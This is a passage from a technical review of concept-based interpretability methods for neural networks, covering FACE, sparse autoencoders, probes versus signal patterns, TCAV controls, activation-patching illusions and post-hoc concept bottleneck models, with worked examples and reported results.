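In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.67. The guarantee is stronger when the method achieves a lower divergence. FACE's divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet allows an average total difference of up to 0.66, out of a possible 2. On CelebA, the limit is 0.20.

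It is also unclear how much the new term contributed. Bhusal and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The divergence was 0.302 at every setting they report from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$, and higher at all the larger settings, reaching 1.87. A weight of $10^{-25}$ is practically zero, so the term never lowered the divergence it penalises in this experiment. FACE's lead over the other methods may come partly from its different starting matrices and optimisation procedure. However, Bhusal and colleagues report that a small penalty improved the results of deletion tests, which is hard to explain if the divergence didn't change.

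Even a divergence of zero would not determine which units to choose. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ from the previous section rebuild the activation $(10, 1)$ exactly, so their divergence is zero, but they misdescribe how the head uses it. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues concluded that the network relies on facial features. FACE's closer agreement with the network's output makes this more plausible, but establishing it would require changing the hair and the face separately.

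### One dictionary per class

FACE, like CRAFT and ACE, builds a separate dictionary for each class. The directions in each dictionary only have to describe images of that class, so they can omit anything those images don't contain.

The fire engine dictionary had two directions, $(2, 0, 1)$ for "red" and $(0, 1, 1)$ for "wheel". Suppose a photograph of a zebra has the activation $(0, 4, 0)$, because stripes raise the second number without the third. The closest non-negative fit gives red a score of 0 and wheel a score of 2, so the explanation includes wheels even though the photograph shows a zebra. The rebuilt activation is $(0, 2, 2)$.

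The prediction can change as well. The head's weights for "fire engine" are 2, 1 and 0. If those for "zebra" are 0, 3 and −3, the original logits are 4 for fire engine and 12 for zebra. After rebuilding, they are 2 and 0, so the network classifies the zebra as a fire engine. This happens even though the factorization worked correctly, because rebuilding fire engine pictures did not require keeping the difference between the second and third numbers, which the head uses to identify a zebra.

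FACE's extra term doesn't remove this problem. The term compares the probabilities of all the classes, but only on pictures from the class whose dictionary FACE is building. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test the dictionaries on other classes' pictures, so their figures don't measure how well the concepts would transfer.

Separate dictionaries also make it hard to compare classes. With 25 directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there would be 25,000 directions for ResNet-34's final activation, which has 512 numbers. "Wheel" might appear in dozens of dictionaries with a slightly different direction in each, and a reader couldn't tell whether the network uses one wheel concept or many. Explaining why a picture is a fire engine rather than a police van requires concepts that apply to both. A sparse autoencoder trained on all the inputs provides such shared concepts, and so does FaCT.

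### Sparse autoencoders trained on outputs

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used a network's later layers to train sparse autoencoders. They compared three training objectives, mainly on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each objective includes a penalty that keeps most concept scores at zero. The standard version minimises the error in reconstructing the activation. The end-to-end version instead puts the reconstructed activation back into the frozen network and minimises the KL divergence between the new and original predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). A combined version also requires the activations in all later layers to stay close to their original values.

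To compare the versions fairly, Braun and colleagues picked three autoencoders that harmed the model's predictions by a similar amount when their output replaced the activations of a middle layer:

| Training objective | Increase in prediction loss | Active concepts per token | Concepts in use overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Output only | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
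| Output and later activations | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The standard autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active concepts as the output-only version to preserve as much performance. A larger dictionary or twice as much training data didn't noticeably close the gap. Many of the standard autoencoder's concepts must therefore describe parts of the activation that matter little to the predictions. This is the best direct evidence for the argument about unused structure, although it comes from small models.

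But the output-only version's activations differed far more from the originals in every later layer, even though the final predictions were similar. The network was apparently computing its predictions differently, perhaps through transformations that it doesn't normally use. Output-only autoencoders that started from different random values also learned quite different concepts, so many sets of directions can produce the same predictions. An explanation built on one of these sets would be faithful to the outputs but could misdescribe the computation.

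The combined version largely avoided this. In later layers its activations stayed about as close to the originals as the standard version's did, and its concepts were similar from run to run. In an automatic test, they were at least as easy to interpret as the standard ones. The main drawback was that training on outputs took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Matching the later activations can't prove that the directions are the network's own units, but it rules out shortcuts that a test on outputs alone would miss.

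### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights gives a cleaner test of where discovered concepts come from. It has not been trained, so any interpretable structure in its activations must come from the data or the network's architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights.

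They scored the concepts with a common automatic procedure. A language model reads texts in which a concept is active and writes a description such as "words about deadlines". A language model then judges whether the words marked in other texts fit this description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. But the scores fell to about chance in a control that replaced the numbers representing each word with random noise, so the procedure can detect a complete lack of structure.

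A short calculation shows how a random network can produce readable concepts. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$ plus some noise, where $z$ is a list of concept scores that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $R$ gives

$$Rx = (RD)\,z + \text{noise}$$

The list $z$ is unchanged, and only the directions are different. An autoencoder may therefore find the input's sparse structure in the output. Heap and colleagues found in simulations that random networks with non-linear steps can also preserve such structure and may even strengthen it, but they did not establish which effect explains the results for language models.

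By contrast, Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that automatic scores did separate trained from random single-layer language models, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap between trained and random models in their small models than in their larger ones. They note that concepts in language are usually rare, whereas useful concepts in chess need not be, so a random network has more sparse structure to pass on when its input is text.

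Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each concept's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the concepts became more abstract. In random models it stayed low, and most concepts responded to only one or a few tokens. The autoencoders had thus found different things in the two kinds of network, but the usual scores did not show the difference. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't mean autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. The autoencoder arguably even describes the random network correctly, since such a network only passes on information about words. But a good score should not be taken as evidence of learned computation.

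### Random directions and known concepts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They first made artificial activations of 100 numbers each, combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, and set each autoencoder to use the correct values for both counts. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most common.

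The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores for each input. It recovered 43%, but 99.9% when all the directions were equally common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions, but the failure depends on the design and the data.

For the test on real activations, from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they restricted what training could change:

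- **Frozen decoder:** the concept directions stay at random values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each concept responds stay at random values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The soft-frozen version came close to full training on every measure. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variation, against 85% for full training, and in another its interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90. It did at least as well as full training on a test of causal editing, which changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

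But a soft-frozen direction has enough room to learn that it can end up far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point allows a turn of about 37 degrees, after which the direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. The fully frozen versions are a purer test, and they did clearly worse. They explained about 60% of the variation and scored roughly 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training.

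Even full freezing made little difference when Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single concept that best identified a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. The frozen-decoder version and the trained one both reached an accuracy of 0.70. With more than 70,000 concepts to choose from, some will match a property by chance, so it is risky to search a large dictionary for a concept and treat a good match as a discovery about the model.

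A more favourable result comes from a task that researchers had already studied in detail. GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) builds a reference dictionary for this task from three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. The dictionary's direction for each value of an attribute is the average activation for sentences with that value, minus the overall average. The paper then tests how well sparse autoencoders can match this dictionary at editing the attributes inside the model.

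Some newer autoencoder designs, trained on sentences from the task, did about as well as the reference. They had therefore captured information that the model uses, in a form that allows precise edits. But they also tended to split one intuitive concept into many, so successful editing doesn't show that the dictionary has the same units as the model. The method also requires researchers to know the relevant attributes beforehand, which is rarely possible where people most need automatic discovery.

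### Whether another run finds the same concepts

If discovered concepts were the model's own, independent runs of a discovery method should find the same ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formalizes this as a requirement that, with unlimited data, separate training runs yield approximately the same directions and concept scores, apart from differences in order and sign. Standard sparse autoencoders are not guaranteed to meet this requirement.

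In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how the match between dictionaries depends on the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired every concept with exactly one concept in the reference, once by the encoder weights that detect it and once by its direction in the decoder. They counted a concept as recovered if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

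| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK design | Recovered, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, even when few of their concepts matched. Weaker matches can be misleading. In one moderately similar pair, the concept from the smaller run responded to medical words and the reference concept to mathematical expressions and code. The study doesn't separate the effect of data from ordinary variation between runs, which would also require knowing how many concepts two runs on the full 500 million tokens share.

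Braun and colleagues found that standard autoencoders learned similar concepts from different random starting values, but Paulo and Belrose found substantial differences, as Ghosh and colleagues recount. The disagreement may come partly from how similarity was measured. Braun and colleagues matched each concept to the nearest direction in the other dictionary, so several concepts could share one match, which one-to-one pairing doesn't allow.

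*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) offers an explanation of what changes between runs. Across several models and autoencoder designs, the concepts that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable concepts had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they occupied much the same low-dimensional regions of activation space in every run. The axes within those regions differed between runs, just as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ span the same plane as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

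Individual importance scores for unstable concepts are therefore unreliable, but their total may be reliable. In the $(10, 1)$ example, the two pairs of directions gave very different contributions with the same sum. Researchers could report the contribution of the whole region without making claims about its axes, as multi-dimensional concept discovery already does for groups of directions.

The later layers may not use a concept even if it reappears in every run, because the concept may only reflect a stable regularity in the data. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same directions every time it runs on the same activations, whatever the head does with them.

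## Concepts a probe can read but the model ignores

Someone who defines a concept with labelled pictures knows which concept the explanation is about, but not whether the network uses it. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the network's activations. But an explanation such as "red paint raised the logit" depends on three assumptions: that a probe can detect red paint from the activations, that repainting a vehicle would move its activation along a known vector, and that moving the activation that way changes the head's output. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first.

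### A perfect probe with the wrong direction

Suppose that $t$ is the redness of a vehicle's paint and $n$ is the redness of the evening light in the picture. The network computes how red the vehicle looks, which depends on both, and how red the light is:

$$a = (t + n,\; n)$$

The best probe, with weights $(1, -1)$, subtracts the second number from the first and recovers $t$ without error. But repainting the vehicle changes only the first number, so the activation moves along $(1, 0)$.

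Now suppose the head detects sunsets and its logit is the second number, $n$, so paint has no effect on it. But TCAV measures how the logit changes along the probe's direction, and a step along $(1, -1)$ lowers the second number by 1. The derivative is therefore −1 for every picture, and the explanation would be that red paint counts against "sunset".

The error can also hide a real effect. If the head multiplies the two numbers by $p$ and $q$ and adds the results, one unit of paint changes the logit by $p$, but the derivative along the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, is $p - q$. When $p$ and $q$ are equal and nonzero, this derivative is zero even though the head responds to paint.

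### Classifier weights and signal patterns

Brain imaging researchers met this problem before it arose for concept directions. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measurement channels, one that picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

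In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel. The best classifier still gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps cancel the noise in the first. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and the signal's own footprint in the channels a pattern. For a single concept, one can compute the pattern $p$ from the filter $w$:

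$$p = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^{\mathsf T} a)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If $t$ and $n$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the example gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the denominator is 1. The pattern is the direction in which paint really moves the activation, and the sunset head's derivative along it is zero, as it should be.

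Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this correction to concept explanations. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the average activation of pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. To test the pattern, they made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, for instance by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion, and measured how the activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern was closer to this change than the probe's weights were. The weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

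They also built a test in which the network had to use known concepts. Each of ten classes of artificial birds had one defining part, such as a wing or beak, and all other parts were random. TCAV gave the defining parts the strongest possible scores on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 when it used patterns as concept directions. When it used classifier weights instead, the scores on these two networks were weaker, and the measured effect had the wrong sign for some pictures of wings. Both methods gave perfect scores on a third network, ResNet18.

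A wrong direction also matters when repairing a network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that relied partly on timestamps, then retrained them with a penalty on the head's sensitivity along the "timestamp" direction. In VGG16, the timestamp initially accounted for 62% of the relevance in heatmaps. Retraining reduced this only to between 54% and 60% when the direction came from the weights of one of four kinds of classifier, but to 26% when it came from the pattern. No direction reduced it much in the other two networks.

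Classifier weights are still better for deciding whether a concept is present, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern is also correct only if the concept is unrelated to everything else in the labelled pictures. Suppose people tend to photograph red vehicles at sunset, so that $n$ rises by 0.5 on average when $t$ rises by 1. The pattern becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the sunset head now appears to respond positively to paint.

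### What the labelled pictures add

The probe's direction depends on the labelled pictures as well as on the network. If the photographer took all the vehicles at noon, $n$ would always be zero. A probe that avoids unnecessary weights would then learn $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, -1)$. The derivative for the sunset head would be 0 instead of −1, even though the network and the concept are the same.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that the direction TCAV learns for a concept can depend heavily on the pictures used to learn it. They explained one scene classifier with two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, and compared the directions TCAV learned for 32 concepts that occur in both. The two directions for a concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Yet both sets of directions detected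 their concepts well, with an average score of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, where guessing would give 50%.

Other explanation methods were just as sensitive to the choice of labelled pictures. When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to the classifier's predictions, "dog" was among the top concepts for corn fields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. For hockey arenas, ADE20k gave "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", while Pascal gave "plaything" and "road". The researchers suspect this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data.

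Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether the concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises bathrooms by recognising toilets and showers, it should recognise toilets and showers at least as well. They trained linear models to detect the concepts and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird pictures, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts used to explain it, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

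Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation must use concepts that are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can combine many unreliable cues into a reliable decision. For example, a weak toilet detector could still contribute to a prediction of "bathroom". Their result still counts against the simple account that the network first identifies the objects and then infers the scene from them.

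Readers are poorly placed to catch such errors. In a study with 125 participants, people who checked 8 concepts against a picture recognised 72% of those present, while people who checked 32 recognised 57%. With 8 concepts, they correctly identified which of four classes the model had predicted 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example pictures of each class.

### Layers, companions and locations

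In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) distinguish the concepts a network represents from the concepts it uses. To know which concepts a network must be using, they created Elements, a set of artificial pictures of shapes with various colours and textures. A network can classify the pictures accurately only if it uses the concepts that define the classes.

Explanations can contradict each other from layer to layer. For the class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, although probes could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" mattered for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in a minority of the combinations of concept and class, 14% on ImageNet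 and 23% on Elements.

Some conflict is expected on mathematical grounds. Nicolson and colleagues call two directions consistent if adding one at an early layer always has the same effect as adding the other at a later layer. They prove that this is possible only if the layers in between compute a linear function, or the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly along the first direction. Ordinary networks contain steps that replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to the input of such a step raises the output by 1 if the input was 3 but does nothing if it was −3, so no single later direction can match both cases.

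A direction labelled with one concept can also encode another. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red, though some were other colours. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave "red" a high score alongside "striped" and "triangle". But the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so it probably did not need them to be red. When colours and shapes were unrelated in the training pictures, the high score for "red" disappeared. Using the difference between average activations as the direction would not separate the two concepts, since every picture with a red shape also contains a triangle.

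A concept direction can encode location in the same way. A "striped" direction learned from pictures with stripes on the left had a high score for the class "striped triangles on the left", while one learned from stripes on the right often had no significant effect. Researchers can use this to test whether position matters, but it is misleading to label such a direction just "striped".

In a medical example, the problem came from the negative examples, the pictures *without* the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and learned directions for features that dermatologists look for. The probes were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures of skin, and 60–75% accurate when they were pictures in which an expert had marked the feature as absent. But in the second set, the direction for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to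 the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared their negative examples. The TCAV scores looked reassuring, since many agreed across layers and the irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. They nonetheless concluded that neither set of directions could support a meaningful explanation.

### What the random control rules out

TCAV requires scores to differ consistently from 0.5 over repeated training runs, which rules out results that depend on chance in a single run. In one layer of a network that Kim and colleagues studied, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test excluded the result.

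The control doesn't rule out an error that occurs in every run. In the sunset example, each run returns a direction close to $(1, -1)$, and the logit falls along it for every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 0 each time, and the effect of paint comes out as highly significant even though the head ignores it.

Kim and colleagues had better evidence for their method from their experiment with printed captions. TCAV's scores closely followed how much each network relied on the image, as estimated from its accuracy on caption-free pictures. They learned the "caption" direction from images in which they had randomly shuffled all the other pixels. This removed most of what could have been confused with the captions, which is rarely possible with labelled photographs.

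A stricter control randomises the network, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish, applies this control to probes. It gives the language model BERT random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and trains a probe to predict from the activations whether a review is positive. The probe still does better than guessing, and the paper recommends comparing every result with the same analysis of a randomised network. For probes, this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. If a concept passes, training has made it more readable, but the head may still not use it.

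Some importance scores don't use the head. Crabbé and van der Schaar let a concept occupy a curved region of activation space, which helps when no flat boundary separates striped animals from plain ones. Their score for a class is the share of its pictures whose activations lie in that region, so it measures how strongly the concept and the class are associated in the activations, not whether the concept affects the output.

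### Removing a concept

A more direct test of use is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes. One version, called amnesic probing, removes whatever a probe can read. But the result depends on how one removes it, as it did for "wheel" in the fire engine example. In the sunset example, moving to the nearest activation at which the probe's score is zero changes

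$$(t + n,\; n) \quad \text{to} \quad \left(n + \tfrac{t}{2},\; n + \tfrac{t}{2}\right)$$

The probe now reads zero, but the sunset head's output has changed from $n$ to $n + t/2$. The removal altered the number that measures light, so the test wrongly indicates that the head was using paint.

One can avoid this by using the probe's weights to measure the concept and the pattern to remove it. Subtracting $t$ times $(1, 0)$ gives $(n, n)$, so the probe again reads zero and the model's output is still $n$. This requires finding the right pattern, which has the difficulties described above. Repainting the vehicle in the picture doesn't require a direction, but it is harder to do realistically.

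An unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If a researcher removes a concept from one pathway and another takes over, the output may not change even though the network normally uses the concept.

### Swapping part of an activation

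Instead of removing a concept, one can replace its value with the value from another input. Researchers mostly do this in language models, where the method is called activation patching. To swap only the part along a direction $v$ of length 1, one takes the activation $a$ for one input and the activation $a_{\text{source}}$ for another and computes

$$a' = a + \big(v^{\mathsf T} a_{\text{source}} - v^{\mathsf T} a\big)\, v$$

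*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) showed that a network may not store a concept along $v$ even if the output changes as it would for the other concept value.

Suppose a network turns a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$. The head multiplies the three entries by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is $x$. This output comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

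Swapping in the value from $x = 5$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activation for $x = 1$ from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The edit works perfectly without changing the entry that the network normally uses, because the difference in the first entry activates the second, which is normally inactive. Swapping either of these two entries alone would not have changed the output.

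Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model has to complete a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that carries the order of the two names, both in the hidden units of an MLP layer (a block that transforms the activation at each position) and in the residual stream (the running total to which all layers add their outputs). The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses.

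| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights remove. Swapping the layer's whole activation, which should include anything useful in the direction, slightly strengthened the original preference. In the residual stream, the effect remained under both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

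They saw the same thing with factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction could change the city in which the model placed a landmark, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also proved that each such swap is equivalent to a small edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it.

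Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often include a disconnected part. In the small network, even the obviously correct direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, would count as illusory by Makelov and colleagues' test. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

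The vector gives 1.8 only if it is left at its reduced length. It gives the full 5 when scaled to length 1, as the formula for swapping requires. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the head has a single output and only one direction in the activation affects it. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test, but not their calculation. The MLP layer in GPT-2 has hundreds of outputs, so the test is more informative there.

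Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the MLP layer reversed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas they have seen about 85% success with the same search method on another model and task. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that the effect on the logits is large for a single component. The factual recall results are harder to dismiss because those swaps did change the model's answers.

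The two sides agree about what happens in the small network but disagree about what to call it. Wu and colleagues regard a pathway that an edit can activate as a real fact about the network, and such a pathway matters to anyone who wants to control the output. But it does not explain why the network gave its original output, because the second entry was zero and contributed nothing. Checking whether the edited activation could occur naturally is not enough to identify the problem. No input produces $(3, 2, 1)$, but swapping along the correct direction gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces either.

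The correct direction differs from others in its role when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues gave evidence of this role for a direction in the residual stream. They identified the earlier components that write to it and showed that its values differ strongly between the two name orders in unedited sentences.

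## Projecting a model onto concepts from outside it

Probing and patching leave the network's head in place. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model replaces the head with a new classifier that receives only concept scores. The concepts come from another dataset or from the vocabulary of a vision-language model such as CLIP. With CLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the list of concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts that links "truck" to "bumper", for example. They keep the early layers and the concept directions fixed and train only the new classifier, $\tilde g$, to predict a picture's label $y$ from its concept scores, $u(x)$:

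$$\min_{\tilde g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde g(u(x)),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, \Omega(\tilde g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the prediction error, $\Omega$ is a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The original network's output doesn't appear in the formula.

The main advantages are that every concept has a readable name and nobody has to annotate the task's own pictures. Experts can also choose the vocabulary. For separating malignant from benign skin lesions, eight concepts that dermatologists use gave a score of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On bird pictures, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to do equally well. The results were worse on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 70%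 to 52% with labelled concepts and to 60% with a longer list from CLIP's text encoder.

People can also correct the new model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made nine tasks in which the training pictures for one class also contained a misleading object, such as a cat beside every keyboard. Thirty volunteers looked at the ten concepts with the largest weights for that class and removed the ones that made no sense. This took about 34 seconds per task and raised accuracy on the class from 62% to 72% in pictures without the misleading object.

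### Which model the explanation describes

Removing "cat" from the new classifier changes only that classifier and doesn't show whether the original network's head relied on cats. Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves warn that the new classifier's weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect.

The two models share their early layers, so the concept scores can at least show what information was available to the original head. The new classifier's weights can be evidence about the original head only if the two give the same outputs on the same pictures, including the same mistakes. Similar accuracy, such as the 61.2% and 58.8% the two models reached on the bird pictures, doesn't ensure this.

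Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness is the right question here. Kumar and Ahuja exclude concept bottleneck models from their study because these models are meant to replace the original network. In their view, merging the explanation with the model removes the need for faithfulness checks. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply the term to the projection, meaning that a score named "red" should track redness in the task's pictures.

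Kumar and Ahuja's argument is correct about the arithmetic. If "red" has a score of 2 and a weight of 4, it did contribute 8 to the new model's logit. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the score measures redness. Schmalwasser and colleagues test this, but their test doesn't compare the new model with the original. Someone who wants to explain the original network has to check both that the scores measure the named concepts and that the two models agree. Even then, the original head may not use those concepts.

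The hybrid version adds a second predictor that uses the raw activation, so the concept weights no longer account for the whole prediction. The weights stay the same, but a concept's net effect may change. Rocchi and colleagues describe this as trading some faithfulness to the bottleneck for accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed a known misleading concept in ten tasks and rescaled the remaining weights. Accuracy rose by about 9 points in the plain version but only about 6 in the hybrid, probably because the second predictor still had access to the misleading information.

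### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

Suppose that a picture's activation is $(3, 1)$ and the original head has weights $(2, -1)$, so the logit is 5. Now project the activation $(x, y)$ onto two directions chosen at random, which give the scores $x + 2y$ and $x - y$. For this picture, the scores are 5 and 2. A new classifier with weights $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac53$ returns

$$\tfrac13 \times 5 + \tfrac53 \times 2 = 5$$

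This is no coincidence of one picture, since

$$\tfrac13 (x + 2y) + \tfrac53 (x - y) = 2x - y$$

for every activation. If someone labels the first score "striped" and the second "red", the explanation will be that stripes contributed 1.67 to the logit and redness 3.33. The new model agrees perfectly with the original, and its contributions add up, but the names mean nothing.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. Take any weighted sum of an activation's $d$ numbers, with weights $w$, and try to reproduce it from $k$ random concept scores. If the random directions have normally distributed entries, the expected squared error of the best new weights satisfies

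$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad (k < d), \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad (k \ge d)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as numbers in the activation.

Fewer can be enough, since $m$ random directions can rebuild any activation from a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues turn this into an explicit classifier. They write each activation as $a = Uz$, where $z$ has only $m$ numbers, and assume that the original head is a weighted sum followed by the conversion to probabilities. A random matrix $P$ with at least $m$ rows produces the concept scores $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $\sigma$ is any function that can be undone. The new classifier can then undo $\sigma$, solve for $z$, rebuild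 the activation and apply the original weights $W$:

$$\tilde g(c) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\, U (PU)^{\dagger} \sigma^{-1}(c)\big)$$

The symbol $\dagger$ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which solves for $z$ exactly because a random $PU$ almost surely has $m$ independent columns.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface. In that case, a known theorem about random projections implies that the number of directions needed to roughly preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of the number of entries in the activation vector. More sharply curved surfaces need more directions, and the new classifier may have to be non-linear. These results show that a suitable classifier exists, but they don't guarantee that training will find it.

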